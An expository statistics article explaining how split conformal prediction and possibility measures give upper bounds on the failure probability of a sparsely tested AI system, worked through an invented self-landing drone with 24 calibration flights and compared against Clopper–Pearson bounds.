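# Conformal prediction for bounding failure probability when test data for an AI system are scarce

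## What is the problem, and how does split conformal prediction work?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a predictive model's output. It uses a record of how wrong the model was on past cases to build a *prediction set*, which is a set of outcomes that contains the next outcome with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones, and the user does not have to assume that the data follow a particular probability distribution. Most people use the method to express uncertainty about a prediction, but the same calculation can also put an upper limit on how plausible it is that a system will fail, even when the system has been tested only a few times.

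Some AI systems are expensive or dangerous to test. For example, a flight test sometimes destroys an autonomous aircraft. The developer may end up with only a few dozen results, perhaps without a single failure, but a regulator, an insurer or the engineer who signs the release still has to judge how likely the next run is to fail. The share of failures in so few tests is a poor guide. A system that fails once in twenty runs will get through 24 independent tests without a failure about 29% of the time, so a clean record of that length doesn't show that a system is safe enough to certify.

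One way to estimate the failure probability is to assume a distribution for the outcomes, such as a normal distribution, fit it to the test results, and calculate the probability of failure from its tail. But a few dozen results are rarely enough to check whether the distribution is accurate in the tail, where the failures are. Conformal prediction doesn't require choosing a distribution, but it gives a particular, fairly weak kind of guarantee.

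### A drone that lands itself

In an invented example, a company has tested a drone that lands itself on a marked pad on 24 flights. The outcome of a flight, y, is the distance in metres from the pad's centre to the point of touchdown. The *failure region*, A, is the set of outcomes that count as failure, which here is every y of 3.0 or more. None of the 24 flights failed. The *failure probability* is the probability that the next flight's outcome falls in A.

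Before the test flights began, the company trained a model on simulated landings. The model takes the conditions x at the start of the descent, such as wind speed and payload, and predicts a distance f(x). A *score* s(x, y) is a number that is larger when the outcome y agrees less well with the prediction. The company uses the absolute prediction error, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|. On the worst flight, the model predicted 0.4 m and the drone came down at 2.7 m, so the score was 2.3. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, call such a function a nonconformity measure, as does much of the literature.

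The 24 flights are the *calibration tests*: results that the company held back from training and uses only to measure how large the prediction errors are. Their scores, in metres and in increasing order, are

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.67, 0.74, 0.82, 0.91, 1.02, 1.15, 1.32, 1.60, 2.30.

### The one assumption

The method requires the calibration tests and the next run to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. To explain this, Shafer and Vovk imagine writing each observed value on a tile and shaking the tiles in a bag. The values are exchangeable if someone who knows what is in the bag is as uncertain about their original order as about the order of random draws from it. For the drone, this means that someone who saw all 25 landing records on unlabelled slips could only guess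 at random which one came from the last flight.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one that data are independent and identically distributed. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable results can depend on one another. Shafer and Vovk give the example of a coin that is tossed twice and is equally likely to be biased towards heads (with a 90% chance of heads) or towards tails (with a 90% chance of tails). Before either toss, each has a 50% chance of landing heads. If the first lands heads, the chance that the second does too rises to 82%, so the tosses are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because heads-then-tails is exactly as likely as tails-then-heads.

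Something similar could be true of the drone. If the production line sometimes misaligns a sensor, and all 25 flights use one airframe, then a bad landing on one flight is a reason to expect bad landings on the others. This dependence doesn't harm the method, but anything that sets the next flight apart from the tests does, such as stronger wind or worn motors.

### The procedure

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the split version of the method in essentially these steps:

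1. Train the model on data that do not include the calibration tests, and choose the score.
2. Freeze both.
3. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n calibration tests and sort them.
4. Choose an error level α and compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Let q be the k-th smallest score.
5. For the next run, with conditions x, the prediction set is every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

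For the drone, setting α = 0.08 gives a 92% set. The rank is 25 × 0.92 = 23, and the 23rd smallest of the 24 errors is 1.60 m. If the model predicts a distance of 0.8 m for the next flight, the set contains every distance within 1.60 m of that prediction. Since distances cannot be negative, the set runs from 0 to 2.4 m.

The training data can come from almost anywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues require only that the calibration tests and the next run be exchangeable once the training data are given. Training on landings from a separate simulator meets this condition, however crude the simulator is. A poor simulator produces a poor model, with large errors and a wide prediction set, but the coverage guarantee still holds. All 24 real flights can therefore be used for calibration, which helps a good deal when tests are scarce.

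The guarantee depends on the freeze. A model usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so scores taken from training cases would be too small and the set too narrow. A less obvious mistake is to use the calibration flights to choose between models. Suppose the company has two trained models and keeps whichever had the smaller errors on those flights. Either model alone would have come with the guarantee, but the chosen one does not, because the selection favours small errors on the 24 calibration flights but not on the 25th. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain this problem in an exercise.

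Any frozen score gives valid coverage, but a badly chosen one can give sets too wide to use. A common refinement divides the error by an estimate of how much the outcome varies under the conditions x. For the drone, this would give narrower sets in still air and wider ones in gusts.

### Why the set covers the next outcome

The proof uses ranks. Because the score is a fixed function, applying it to n + 1 exchangeable runs gives n + 1 exchangeable scores. We first assume that no two scores are equal. If we rank them from smallest to largest, the next run's score, Sₙ₊₁, has each rank from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).

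The next outcome lies in the prediction set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. There is a small wrinkle here, because q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores alone, while the rank just described counts the next run's score too. It turns out not to matter. If Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and its rank among all n + 1 is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ > q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is at least k + 1. So, for k no larger than n,

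P(next outcome in the set) = P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the drone this is 23/25, or exactly 92%. Tied scores can only raise the coverage, because an outcome whose score equals q counts as inside the set. Without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), which is four percentage points for 24 tests. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas, 2021) states both limits conditionally on the training data, so the guarantee applies to the particular model the company trained, not to an average over models it might have trained.

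The "+ 1" in the rank matters when there are few tests. Without it, the rank for a 95% set based on 24 observed errors would be 24 × 0.95 = 22.8, rounded up to 23. By the argument above, using the 23rd smallest error gives a coverage of only 92%. The correct rank is 25 × 0.95 = 23.75, rounded up to 24, so the 95% set has to use the largest observed error.

A 99% set would need the 25th smallest error, but there are only 24. By convention, q is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). The method seems to have no alternative, because there is a 4% chance that the next flight produces the largest error of all 25, and without further assumptions the first 24 errors don't limit how large that error could be.

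The 92% is a probability over the calibration tests and the next run together, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) note in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. This is a *marginal guarantee*. If many companies each flew 24 test flights and then one more, about 92% of their sets would contain the last outcome. For the 24 errors that one company happened to get, the probability may be higher or lower. Shafer and Vovk put this in terms of betting. Before any of the flights, it would be safe to offer odds of 23 to 2 that the set will contain the outcome, but someone who has seen the 24 errors may want to withdraw the offer. The remaining 8% is therefore not a confidence bound, which is a number computed from tests that lies above the true failure probability in, say, 95% of repetitions of the testing.

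### Where the method comes from, and what people ask of it

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on it, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005. The original form, now called full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each candidate outcome y, the user adds y to the data as if it had happened, retrains the model and checks whether the score of y is unusual compared with the other scores. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, call this computationally infeasible for deep neural networks. To avoid the repeated retraining, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines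 for Regression*, introduced the split version, which trains the model only once.

Split conformal prediction cannot use the same result for both training and calibration. This matters little to a company with a simulator, but a company with only 24 flights would have to use some of them for training, leaving fewer for calibration. Some methods compromise by training on all but one result at a time and scoring the one left out, but for a method of this type, Gupta and colleagues prove coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 84% where the split version has 92%.

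A smaller α gives a higher rank and a wider set, so the sets for different levels nest inside one another. For the drone's next flight, with its predicted distance of 0.8 m, they look like this:

| Level (1 − α) | Rank k | Score q (m) | Prediction set (m from centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 0.61 | 0.19 to 1.41 |
| 80% | 20 | 1.02 | 0 to 1.82 |
| 92% | 23 | 1.60 | 0 to 2.40 |
| 96% | 24 | 2.30 | 0 to 3.10 |
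| 99% | 25 | infinite | every distance |

Someone would normally choose a row of this table and read off which outcomes are plausible at that level. A safety assessor instead starts with the outcomes that count as failure (every landing 3.0 m or more from the centre) and wants to know how plausible they are. The 92% set does not overlap the failure region but the 96% set does, which gives a rough answer. To get a number, the assessor has to treat the whole family of sets as a possibility measure, a kind of upper probability that assigns a value to any region of outcomes.

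## How do nested prediction sets become a bound on a failure region?

The predicted distance for the drone's next landing is 0.8 m from the pad's centre. A landing at 3.0 m lies in the 96% prediction set but not in the 92% set. The set grows in steps as the error level α falls from 1 towards 0, and it includes 3.0 m once α drops below 0.08. This threshold measures how plausible the outcome is, because distances close to the prediction enter the set while α is still large, and distances far from it enter only when α is small.

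The *contour*, written π(y), records this threshold for every outcome y. Nobody has to build the sets to find it, because it equals a simple fraction:

π(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

A landing at 3.0 m would be an error of 2.2 m. Only one of the 24 calibration scores, 2.30, is that large, so π(3.0) = 2/25 = 0.08. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next flight itself, whose own score would be 2.2 if it landed there. Some other values for the same flight are:

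| Landing distance y (m) | Error (m) | Calibration scores at least as large | π(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 19 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The contour stays at 0.04 for all landing distances beyond 3.10 m. The prediction set for level 1 − α contains every outcome y with π(y) above α, so the contour and the family of prediction sets can each be computed from the other.

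Statisticians call π(y) the conformal p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one at hand if some hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the next flight lands at y and is exchangeable with the tests, and a larger score is a more extreme result.

### From single outcomes to a region

The assessor wants a value for the failure region as a whole. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, proposed using the contour to define a *possibility measure*. This is an upper probability that gives a region A the largest contour value found in it:

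upper value of A = sup π(y) over all y in A.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no value in the region exceeds, and it equals the maximum when one exists. When A is the failure region, this upper value is the *supremum bound*. For the flight above, the contour never rises as the landing point moves outwards from 0.8 m. Its largest value in the failure region is therefore at the near edge, 3.0 m, which gives a supremum bound of 0.08.

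Each region also has a lower value, equal to one minus the upper value of everything outside the region. In possibility theory, this is called the region's *necessity*. The predicted distance, where the contour is 1, lies outside the failure region, so the lower value of failure is 1 − 1 = 0. A safe landing has a lower value of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and an upper value of 1.

Cella and Martin (2021), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, interpret the two values as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next flight fails. Someone who adopts these values would sell the ticket for 8 cents or more but would pay nothing to buy it. Between those prices they would do neither. With a single probability, the buying and selling prices would be the same, so they could not decline to bet because the evidence is thin.

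The supremum has a convenient shortcut. The contour can only fall as the score rises, so the most plausible outcome in A is the one with the smallest score. If s_A is that smallest score, then

supremum bound = (1 + number of calibration scores at least s_A) / (n + 1).

Suppose on a windier day the model predicts a distance of 1.2 m. The nearest failure is 1.8 m from the prediction, so s_A = 1.8. One calibration score is at least that large, so the bound is again 2/25 = 0.08. If the model predicts 1.5 m, the gap shrinks to 1.5 m, two scores (1.60 and 2.30) are at least as large, and the bound rises to 3/25 = 0.12. On a calm day with a prediction of 0.5 m, the gap is 2.5 m, no calibration score is that large, and the bound is 1/25 = 0.04. If the prediction is inside the failure region, s_A is 0 and the bound is 1.

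Cella and Martin start from full conformal prediction, which needs a separate calculation for each candidate outcome, so they evaluate the contour on a grid of candidates and take the largest value at the grid points inside A. That value can be too low, because the most plausible point in A may lie between grid points, and a safety bound that is too low understates the risk. Split conformal prediction usually avoids this problem because the score is a fixed function and s_A is often the distance from the prediction to the edge of the region. If the region has a complicated shape, the assessor can replace s_A with any smaller number that is easier to find. This can only raise the count, so the bound is still safe.

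### Why the largest value and not the sum

A region's bound is the plausibility π(y) of its most plausible outcome, even when the region contains infinitely many outcomes. This may seem odd, because probabilities of separate outcomes add up. Cella and Martin derive the rule from a random set. In this example, a whole number r is drawn from 1 to 25, with each equally likely, and the set contains every outcome whose score would rank r-th or lower among all 25 scores. The possible sets are the same prediction sets as before. For the flight with a predicted distance of 0.8 m, drawing 23 gives the 92% set, drawing 24 the 96% set and drawing 25 every distance. The draw is unrelated to how the drone behaves, but the chance that the random set contains an outcome y is exactly π(y). The set contains 3.0 m only if r is 24 or 25, so the plausibility of 3.0 m is 2/25.

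The upper value of a region is the chance that the random set overlaps it. Because the sets are nested, any set that overlaps the failure region must include the region's most plausible point, 3.0 m. The same two draws therefore count for the region as for that point, so the region's upper value is also 2/25.

The random set is a guess at the unknown rank of the next run's score. By exchangeability, that rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 25 (leaving ties aside). Cella and Martin show that a random set less likely to include some of the ranks would no longer have the required guarantee. They also describe a version in which a weighted coin toss determines whether to drop the highest rank from the set. This makes the coverage exact instead of slightly too high. But two analysts with the same data could then report different answers, and the set is sometimes empty, so Cella and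 Martin present this version only for its theoretical interest.

There is also a practical argument against adding. Vovk and colleagues have turned conformal ranks into an ordinary probability distribution, in which an interval's probability is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at its two ends. Cella and Martin object that this difference can be far too small for an interval that contains the outcome. For the drone to land between 3.00 and 3.05 m, it would have to overshoot by 2.20 to 2.25 m. None of the 24 errors lies in that range, so the interval would get a probability of about zero. So would most other 5 cm intervals, yet the drone has to land somewhere. An assessor who ruled out every interval with a tiny probability would often rule out the one where the drone lands. The supremum rule gives the interval from 3.00 to 3.05 m a value of 0.08.

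The drawback of this protection is that the bound depends only on the most plausible outcome in the failure region. A 5 cm interval at the edge of the region, where that outcome lies, gets the same bound as the whole region, so the company gains nothing by showing that only a narrow band of outcomes is dangerous.

The rule is very helpful when there are many kinds of failure. Suppose a landing between 3.0 and 4.0 m from the centre damages the drone and a landing beyond 4.0 m endangers bystanders. For the flight with a prediction of 0.8 m, the upper values are 0.08 and 0.04, so the upper value for "one or the other" is the larger, 0.08. With ordinary upper bounds on two probabilities, the assessor would have to add them and report 0.12, and with fifty failure modes the sum could exceed 1. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density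 Regions* that the maximum rule doesn't require the regions to be separate, so the failure modes can overlap.

However, all the regions must lie under one contour. If the company had one set of calibration scores for landing distance and another for battery temperature, it would have two contours. The larger of the two bounds would not be a valid bound on the probability that at least one failure occurs, so the company would have to add them. It could instead treat distance and temperature as a single outcome with two coordinates and score them together. Cella and Martin do this with data on 60 cars, treating each car's weight and engine displacement as one outcome. Their score is larger for pairs of values nearer the outside of the existing data. This gives one contour over the whole plane, so a failure region could be any part of that plane.

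### The distributions that fit under the bound

An upper probability also defines a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution P for which P(A) is at most the upper probability of A, for every region A. For the flight with a prediction of 0.8 m, the set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on a landing at exactly 0.8 m. It also includes one that puts 92% at 0.8 m and 8% at 3.0 m. It excludes any distribution that puts 10% at 3.0 m or beyond, because the upper probability of that region is 0.08.

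*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a distribution belongs to the credal set if and only if it gives every prediction set at least its stated probability. Here, that means at least 92% within 2.40 m, at least 96% within 3.10 m, and so on through the nested family.

They also prove that no bound smaller than the supremum holds for every distribution in the credal set. For any outcome y in the failure region, the distribution that gives y probability π(y) and puts the rest on an outcome where the contour is 1 satisfies all the limits. Its failure probability is at least π(y), and we can choose y so that π(y) is as close to the supremum as we like.

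Caprio and colleagues showed that the prediction region from full conformal prediction is the "imprecise highest density region" of the credal set, the smallest region that every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. They treated split conformal prediction as producing the same region, but Caprio (2025), in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction*, states that the two versions do not always give the same region for finite samples, and leaves the split version to later work. Chau and colleagues proved the result for the split version, first for a finite list of labels and then for continuous outcomes. They needed a slightly weaker definition because the contour moves in steps of 1/(n + 1). With 24 calibration tests, for example, no set has a lower value of exactly 90%, and the smallest set that reaches 90% has a lower value of 92%.

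The credal set built from one company's test results may not contain the true distribution of outcomes. Suppose the drone has a 10% chance of overshooting its predicted distance by more than 2.3 m. It would still get through 24 independent flights without doing so about 8% of the time. The upper value for such an overshoot would then be 0.04, and the true distribution would be outside the credal set. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the true distribution must be in the set, which seems too strong for one company's results. Chau and colleagues more carefully describe the set as the distributions compatible with the conformal bounds, and add that it does not by itself identify the true one.

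### When the contour does not reach 1

The credal set exists only if the contour reaches 1 somewhere or comes arbitrarily close to it. Cella and Martin call this condition *consonance*. Caprio and colleagues note that possibility theorists usually call it normalization and use "consonance" for the nesting of the sets. The condition is needed because, if the largest contour value were 0.6, the upper value of the event "some outcome occurs" would also be 0.6, but every probability distribution gives that event a probability of 1.

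With a continuous outcome and the absolute error as the score, the condition always holds, because an outcome equal to the prediction has an error of zero and a contour value of 1. In classification, even the best label may have a fairly large score. Cella and Martin illustrate this with data on the length and main food (invertebrates, fish or something else) of 39 alligators from a lake in Florida. They predict the main food of a 40th alligator that is 2 m long. The score compares an alligator's distance in length from the nearest alligator with the same food to its distance from the nearest one with a different food. Invertebrates are the most plausible label, but 16 of the other 39 alligators have smaller scores, so the contour value for invertebrates is only 24/40 = 0.6. The value is 0.5 for fish and 0.3 for other food.

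Cella and Martin offer two repairs. The first divides every value by the largest one. The second raises the largest value to 1 and leaves the rest alone. Martin Bordini, Destercke and Quost (2023), in *Learning Calibrated Belief Functions from Conformal Predictions*, compare these with a third, which adds the shortfall (here 0.4) to every label. For the alligator, the results are:

| Food | Original contour | Largest value raised to 1 | All divided by the largest | Shortfall added to all |
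|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertebrates | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

All three are safe because they only raise values, which can only enlarge the prediction sets. Raising the largest value alone is the best choice because it leaves the other values unchanged. If "other" were the failure, its bound would stay at 0.30 instead of rising to 0.50 or 0.70. Cella and Martin compared their two repairs on 214 glass samples of six types, using half for fitting and half for evaluation. With either repair, the 95% prediction sets covered the true type 96% of the time, but they contained 2.73 types on average after raising only the largest value and 3.07 after dividing all values. If the most plausible label is a failure, the repair sets the failure bound to 1, which is reasonable.

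All of these repairs remove evidence that a new case is unusual. A low contour for every label suggests that the new case does not resemble any known case, and Cella and Martin raise the possibility that it belongs to a type nobody has listed. Chau and colleagues recommend the same repair as Martin Bordini and colleagues but note that the largest original value can be reported separately. Reporting it seems well worthwhile in a safety assessment, because a repaired contour indicates the same confidence for a familiar run as for a very strange one.

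Martin Bordini and colleagues were early to use split p-values over classes as a possibility measure, and their worked example shows why the 1 in the numerator matters. They have seven calibration scores and four classes. Their formula divides by 8 but leaves out the 1, which gives the classes 0.875, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Including the 1 gives 1, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25, so the largest value is 1, as a possibility measure requires. Leaving it out would be harmful in a safety setting, because a failure region further from the prediction than any observed error would get an upper probability of zero, wrongly implying that a few tests had ruled out failure.

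### Choosing the score

Any frozen score is valid, but the choice can change the bound considerably. The absolute error treats a landing 1.6 m closer to the centre than predicted the same as one 1.6 m further out, although only overshoots can put the drone in the failure region. Suppose the 1.60 m error in the calibration tests came from a flight where the model predicted 1.9 m and the drone landed at 0.3 m. It is odd to count this excellent landing as evidence that the next flight might fail.

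A signed score, s(x, y) = y − f(x), avoids this, because undershoots get negative scores. Suppose that of the five largest errors, those of 1.02 and 1.60 m were undershoots, and the other three (1.15, 1.32 and 2.30 m) were overshoots. The two scores then give these bounds:

| Predicted distance (m) | Gap to failure (m) | Errors at least as large | Bound, absolute score | Overshoots at least as large | Bound, signed score |
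|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.16 |

As long as the prediction is outside the failure region, the signed score never gives a larger bound here than the absolute score, because every overshoot is also an absolute error of the same size. Distances cannot be negative, so the signed score for a flight with a prediction of 1.5 m cannot fall below −1.5. The undershoot of 1.60 m in the calibration tests has a lower score than that, so the contour reaches only 24/25 = 0.96. Counting every undershoot as zero error fixes this small technical problem without changing any bound in the table. An absolute error would make more sense for a system that could fail in both directions, such as a battery that can get too hot or too cold, because a one-sided score would miss one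 of them.

In general, the score should be large for the kind of error that leads to failure. The usual advice is instead to choose the score that gives the narrowest prediction sets. Cella and Martin follow this advice when they draw two contours from the same 50 measurements, one scoring each value by its distance from the median and the other using the value itself as the score. They prefer the first because its contour is narrower. A safety assessor cares about the height of the contour over the failure region and can ignore its width elsewhere.

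A smaller bound can be less useful. Suppose the company ignored its model and used the landing distance y as the score. The smallest score in the failure region would then be 3.0, and the bound would count the test flights that failed. There were none, so the bound would be 0.04 for every flight, whatever the wind. This bound has the same marginal guarantee as the others and is never larger than those in the table. But without the model's predictions it doesn't change with the conditions, so it is less useful for deciding whether to fly today. It would be the same for a flight with a predicted distance of 0.5 m as for one with a predicted distance of 2.0 m.

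Even the signed score depends on the conditions x only through the predicted distance. Two flights with a prediction of 1.2 m therefore get the same bound, although one may be in steady air and the other in gusts. Dividing the error by an estimate of how much landings vary under the conditions x would give the two flights different bounds. A gap of 1.8 m is 3.6 times the typical variation if that variation is 0.5 m, but only 1.5 times if it is 1.2 m. The company would compare these ratios with calibration errors rescaled in the same way. As with the choice between models, it would have to choose the score and the estimate of variation before looking at the calibration tests.

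Chau and colleagues prove a result that at first seems to rule out any such distinction between flights. Researchers often summarise a credal set in one number meant to measure how uncertain a prediction is, such as the range of entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) among the distributions in the set. Chau and colleagues show that, for common regression scores, any such summary that uses only the p-values has the same value for every input. With 24 calibration tests and no ties, the contour for any flight takes the same 25 values, from 1/25 to 1. The entropy summary is therefore log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits, in all weather conditions. The theorem covers absolute errors, errors divided by an estimate of variation, and conformalised quantile regression, which scores an outcome by how far it falls outside a predicted range.

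This result does not apply to the supremum bound on a fixed failure region, because the same p-values occur at different distances from the pad on different flights, while the failure region stays at 3.0 m. Chau and colleagues note that the locations and widths of the sets can still differ between inputs. The assessor should therefore ask about a specific region in metres and not expect a general "uncertainty score" for the flight to be informative.

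### What the possibility reading adds to a p-value

An engineer can compute the p-value of 2/25 for a landing at 3.0 m without using possibility measures. But that p-value concerns a single outcome and doesn't determine a value for "3.0 m or more", "a safe landing" or a combination of failure modes. The possibility measure uses one rule to give each of these an upper bound on its probability, and some probability distribution satisfies all the bounds at once. Cella and Martin prove that the bound for a region also inherits a guarantee from the p-values, which they call strong validity. The probability that the bound is at most α and the next run nevertheless fails is at most α.

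The whole contour also holds more information than any one prediction set. Two images can have the same 95% set of possible labels even though every competing label has a lower p-value for one of them. Chau and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps image classifiers decide when to decline to answer. On four image datasets, they ranked the images by uncertainty and measured accuracy on those that remained as the classifier rejected more of them. Ranking by a summary of the whole contour gave an average accuracy 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points higher than ranking by the size of a single prediction set. The advantage over simpler methods depended on the score, and with three other scores, the classifier's top probability gave a better ranking than any contour summary they tried.

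For decisions about money or harm, the most useful addition is probably an upper limit on expected loss. Caprio lists such limits among the things a credal set provides. Suppose that a landing between 3.0 and 4.0 m from the centre costs $10,000 and one beyond 4.0 m costs $100,000. For the flight with a prediction of 0.8 m, the worst distribution in the credal set gives each of these outcomes a 4% probability. The upper expected loss is 0.04 × $10,000 + 0.04 × $100,000 = $4,400. The company can compare this with the cost of postponing the flight.

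This calculation treats the contour values as amounts of probability, although they come only from the order of the scores. Caprio and colleagues remark that the step from contour to upper probability makes this change from order to quantity. The 24 errors give a landing at 5 m and one at 500 m the same contour value, 0.04. If the loss rose with distance without limit, the credal set would include distributions that put that 4% arbitrarily far out, and the upper expected loss would be infinite. The company therefore has to cap the possible damage using its own knowledge of the drone, such as how far it can fly on a full battery.

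## Does the bound limit the true probability of failure?

For the flight with a predicted distance of 0.8 m, the supremum bound on failure is 0.08. The method doesn't guarantee that the next flight has at most an 8% chance of failing. The true chance could be 15%, and the company could have been lucky in its tests.

### Strong validity and its proof

The guarantee that the bound does carry is the strong validity of Cella and Martin. For every failure region A and every level α,

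P(supremum bound ≤ α and the next run fails) ≤ α.

Like coverage, this is a marginal guarantee, and it requires only exchangeability.

To prove it, suppose the next run fails, so its outcome y lies in A. The supremum bound is the largest contour value in A, so it is at least π(y). If the bound is at most α, then so is π(y).

An outcome with such a low contour value lies outside the prediction set for level 1 − α, and the coverage guarantee limits the chance of that to α. The argument holds for a failure region of any shape.

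Cella and Martin explain how to use the guarantee with an argument borrowed from the statistician Ronald Fisher. When the bound is low, either the next run will not fail or an improbable event has occurred. Suppose an assessor rules out failure on the next run whenever the bound is 0.08 or less. In at most 8% of repetitions of the whole exercise, the assessor will rule out a failure that then happens.

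The name of this property varies between papers. The 2020 paper contrasts strong validity with "weak validity", meaning the coverage of prediction sets. The journal version, *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (Cella and Martin, 2021), calls coverage "Type-1 validity", so the stronger property is Type-2. Cella and Martin's paper on supervised learning calls the stronger property "validity" and uses "uniform validity" for a version that holds for all regions at once.

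### Why a single predictive distribution falls short

An ordinary predictive distribution gives each region one probability instead of a lower and an upper value. Cella and Martin argue that no such distribution can be strongly valid if the analyst has no information beyond the data.

In Cella and Martin's example, an analyst sees five independent values from a uniform distribution between −5 and 5, and wants the probability that a sixth value will fall between 3 and 5. The true probability is 0.2. Cella and Martin try two Bayesian predictive distributions, one from a normal model and one from a flexible mixture of normal distributions. For each, they calculate how often the predictive probability is at most α and the sixth value still falls between 3 and 5. With both distributions, this happens with probability greater than α for a range of α.

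These failures are large. The sixth value is independent of the first five, so the calculated frequency is 0.2 times the chance that the predictive probability is at most α. To break the guarantee at α = 0.15, for instance, a method would have to give a probability of 0.15 or less in over 75% of data sets, when the true probability is 0.2.

The general argument relies on the fact that a predictive distribution usually keeps some probability outside a region, whatever the data. Suppose the predictive probability of a region can never exceed 0.90, but the true probability is 0.95. The outcome then falls in the region 95% of the time, even though the predictive probability is always below 0.92, which violates the guarantee at α = 0.92. The proof needs a condition called tightness, which prevents the predictive distributions from drifting to infinity as the data vary.

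A violation at α = 0.92 would hardly worry a safety assessor, who cares about small values. But the problem can also arise there. Cella and Martin describe a standard Bayesian method, the Dirichlet process prior, that mixes the analyst's initial guess with the observed frequencies. If the guess has the weight of one test, the predictive probability of failure after 24 tests is

(G(A) + number of failed tests) / 25,

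where G(A) is the probability of failure that the analyst assumed before testing. Suppose G(A) was 0.1. After 24 tests without a failure, the method reports 0.1/25 = 0.004. If the drone's true failure probability is 0.04, the chance of 24 clean tests followed by a failure is 0.96²⁴ × 0.04, or about 0.015, which is almost four times the reported value.

With the landing distance itself as the score, the supremum bound is (1 + number of failed tests) / 25. This is the same formula with G(A) = 1, as if the analyst had been certain of failure beforehand. The upper probability of a safe landing can be just as cautious, as if the analyst had been certain of safety. Upper probabilities allow both assumptions, even though no single distribution can give failure and safety a probability of 1 each.

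The same Bayesian method also produced prediction intervals that contained the next value less often than they should in small samples. Cella and Martin simulated 5,000 data sets of 20 observations from each of three distributions and computed 90% prediction intervals. The intervals contained the next value 88% of the time for normal data, 80% for skewed data and 73% for data from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. With 40 observations, the figures were 92%, 91% and 85%.

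### From strong validity to the failure probability

The bound that uses landing distance as its score is the easiest one to compare with the true failure probability, because it depends only on the number of failed tests. Suppose that flights are independent and each fails with probability p. The next flight's result is then independent of the bound, and strong validity becomes

p × P(bound ≤ α) ≤ α, or P(bound ≤ α) ≤ α/p.

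This restriction is weak. If the true failure probability p is 0.08, it allows the company to report half that, 0.04, in up to 50% of test campaigns. The actual share is 0.92²⁴, or 13.5%, because the company reports 0.04 only when all 24 tests succeed.

Cella and Martin describe their guarantee as implying that, among data sets with a small upper probability, the true probability cannot be any larger on average. This seems too strong, because the drone's failure probability is still 0.08 in every campaign that reports 0.04. The inequality limits the product of the probability that a campaign reports 0.04 and the failure probability. That product is 0.135 × 0.08, or about 0.011, which is well below 0.04.

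They also contrast strong validity with a more demanding property that Denœux proposed in 2006. This property requires that, in at least a chosen share of repetitions, the upper probability of every region is at least its true probability. The supremum bound doesn't have this property at any useful level, as the 13.5% of lucky campaigns suggests.

Someone who wants a limit on p itself can use a confidence bound. The standard choice for counts of failures is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. It is the largest p that would still give the observed number of failures, or fewer, with a probability of at least 5%. After 24 tests without a failure, this means solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.117. The two methods compare as follows:

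| Failed tests out of 24 | Supremum bound | 95% Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.240 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the true failure probability p in at most 5% of campaigns, whatever p is. The supremum bound can fall below p far more often. If p is just above 0.08, the supremum bound is too low whenever there are fewer than two failures, which happens in about 42% of campaigns.

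The marginal guarantee is safe in the sense that the supremum bound with this score overstates p on average. The bound's mean over campaigns is p + (1 − p)/25, so for a drone that fails 5% of the time, the mean bound is 0.088.

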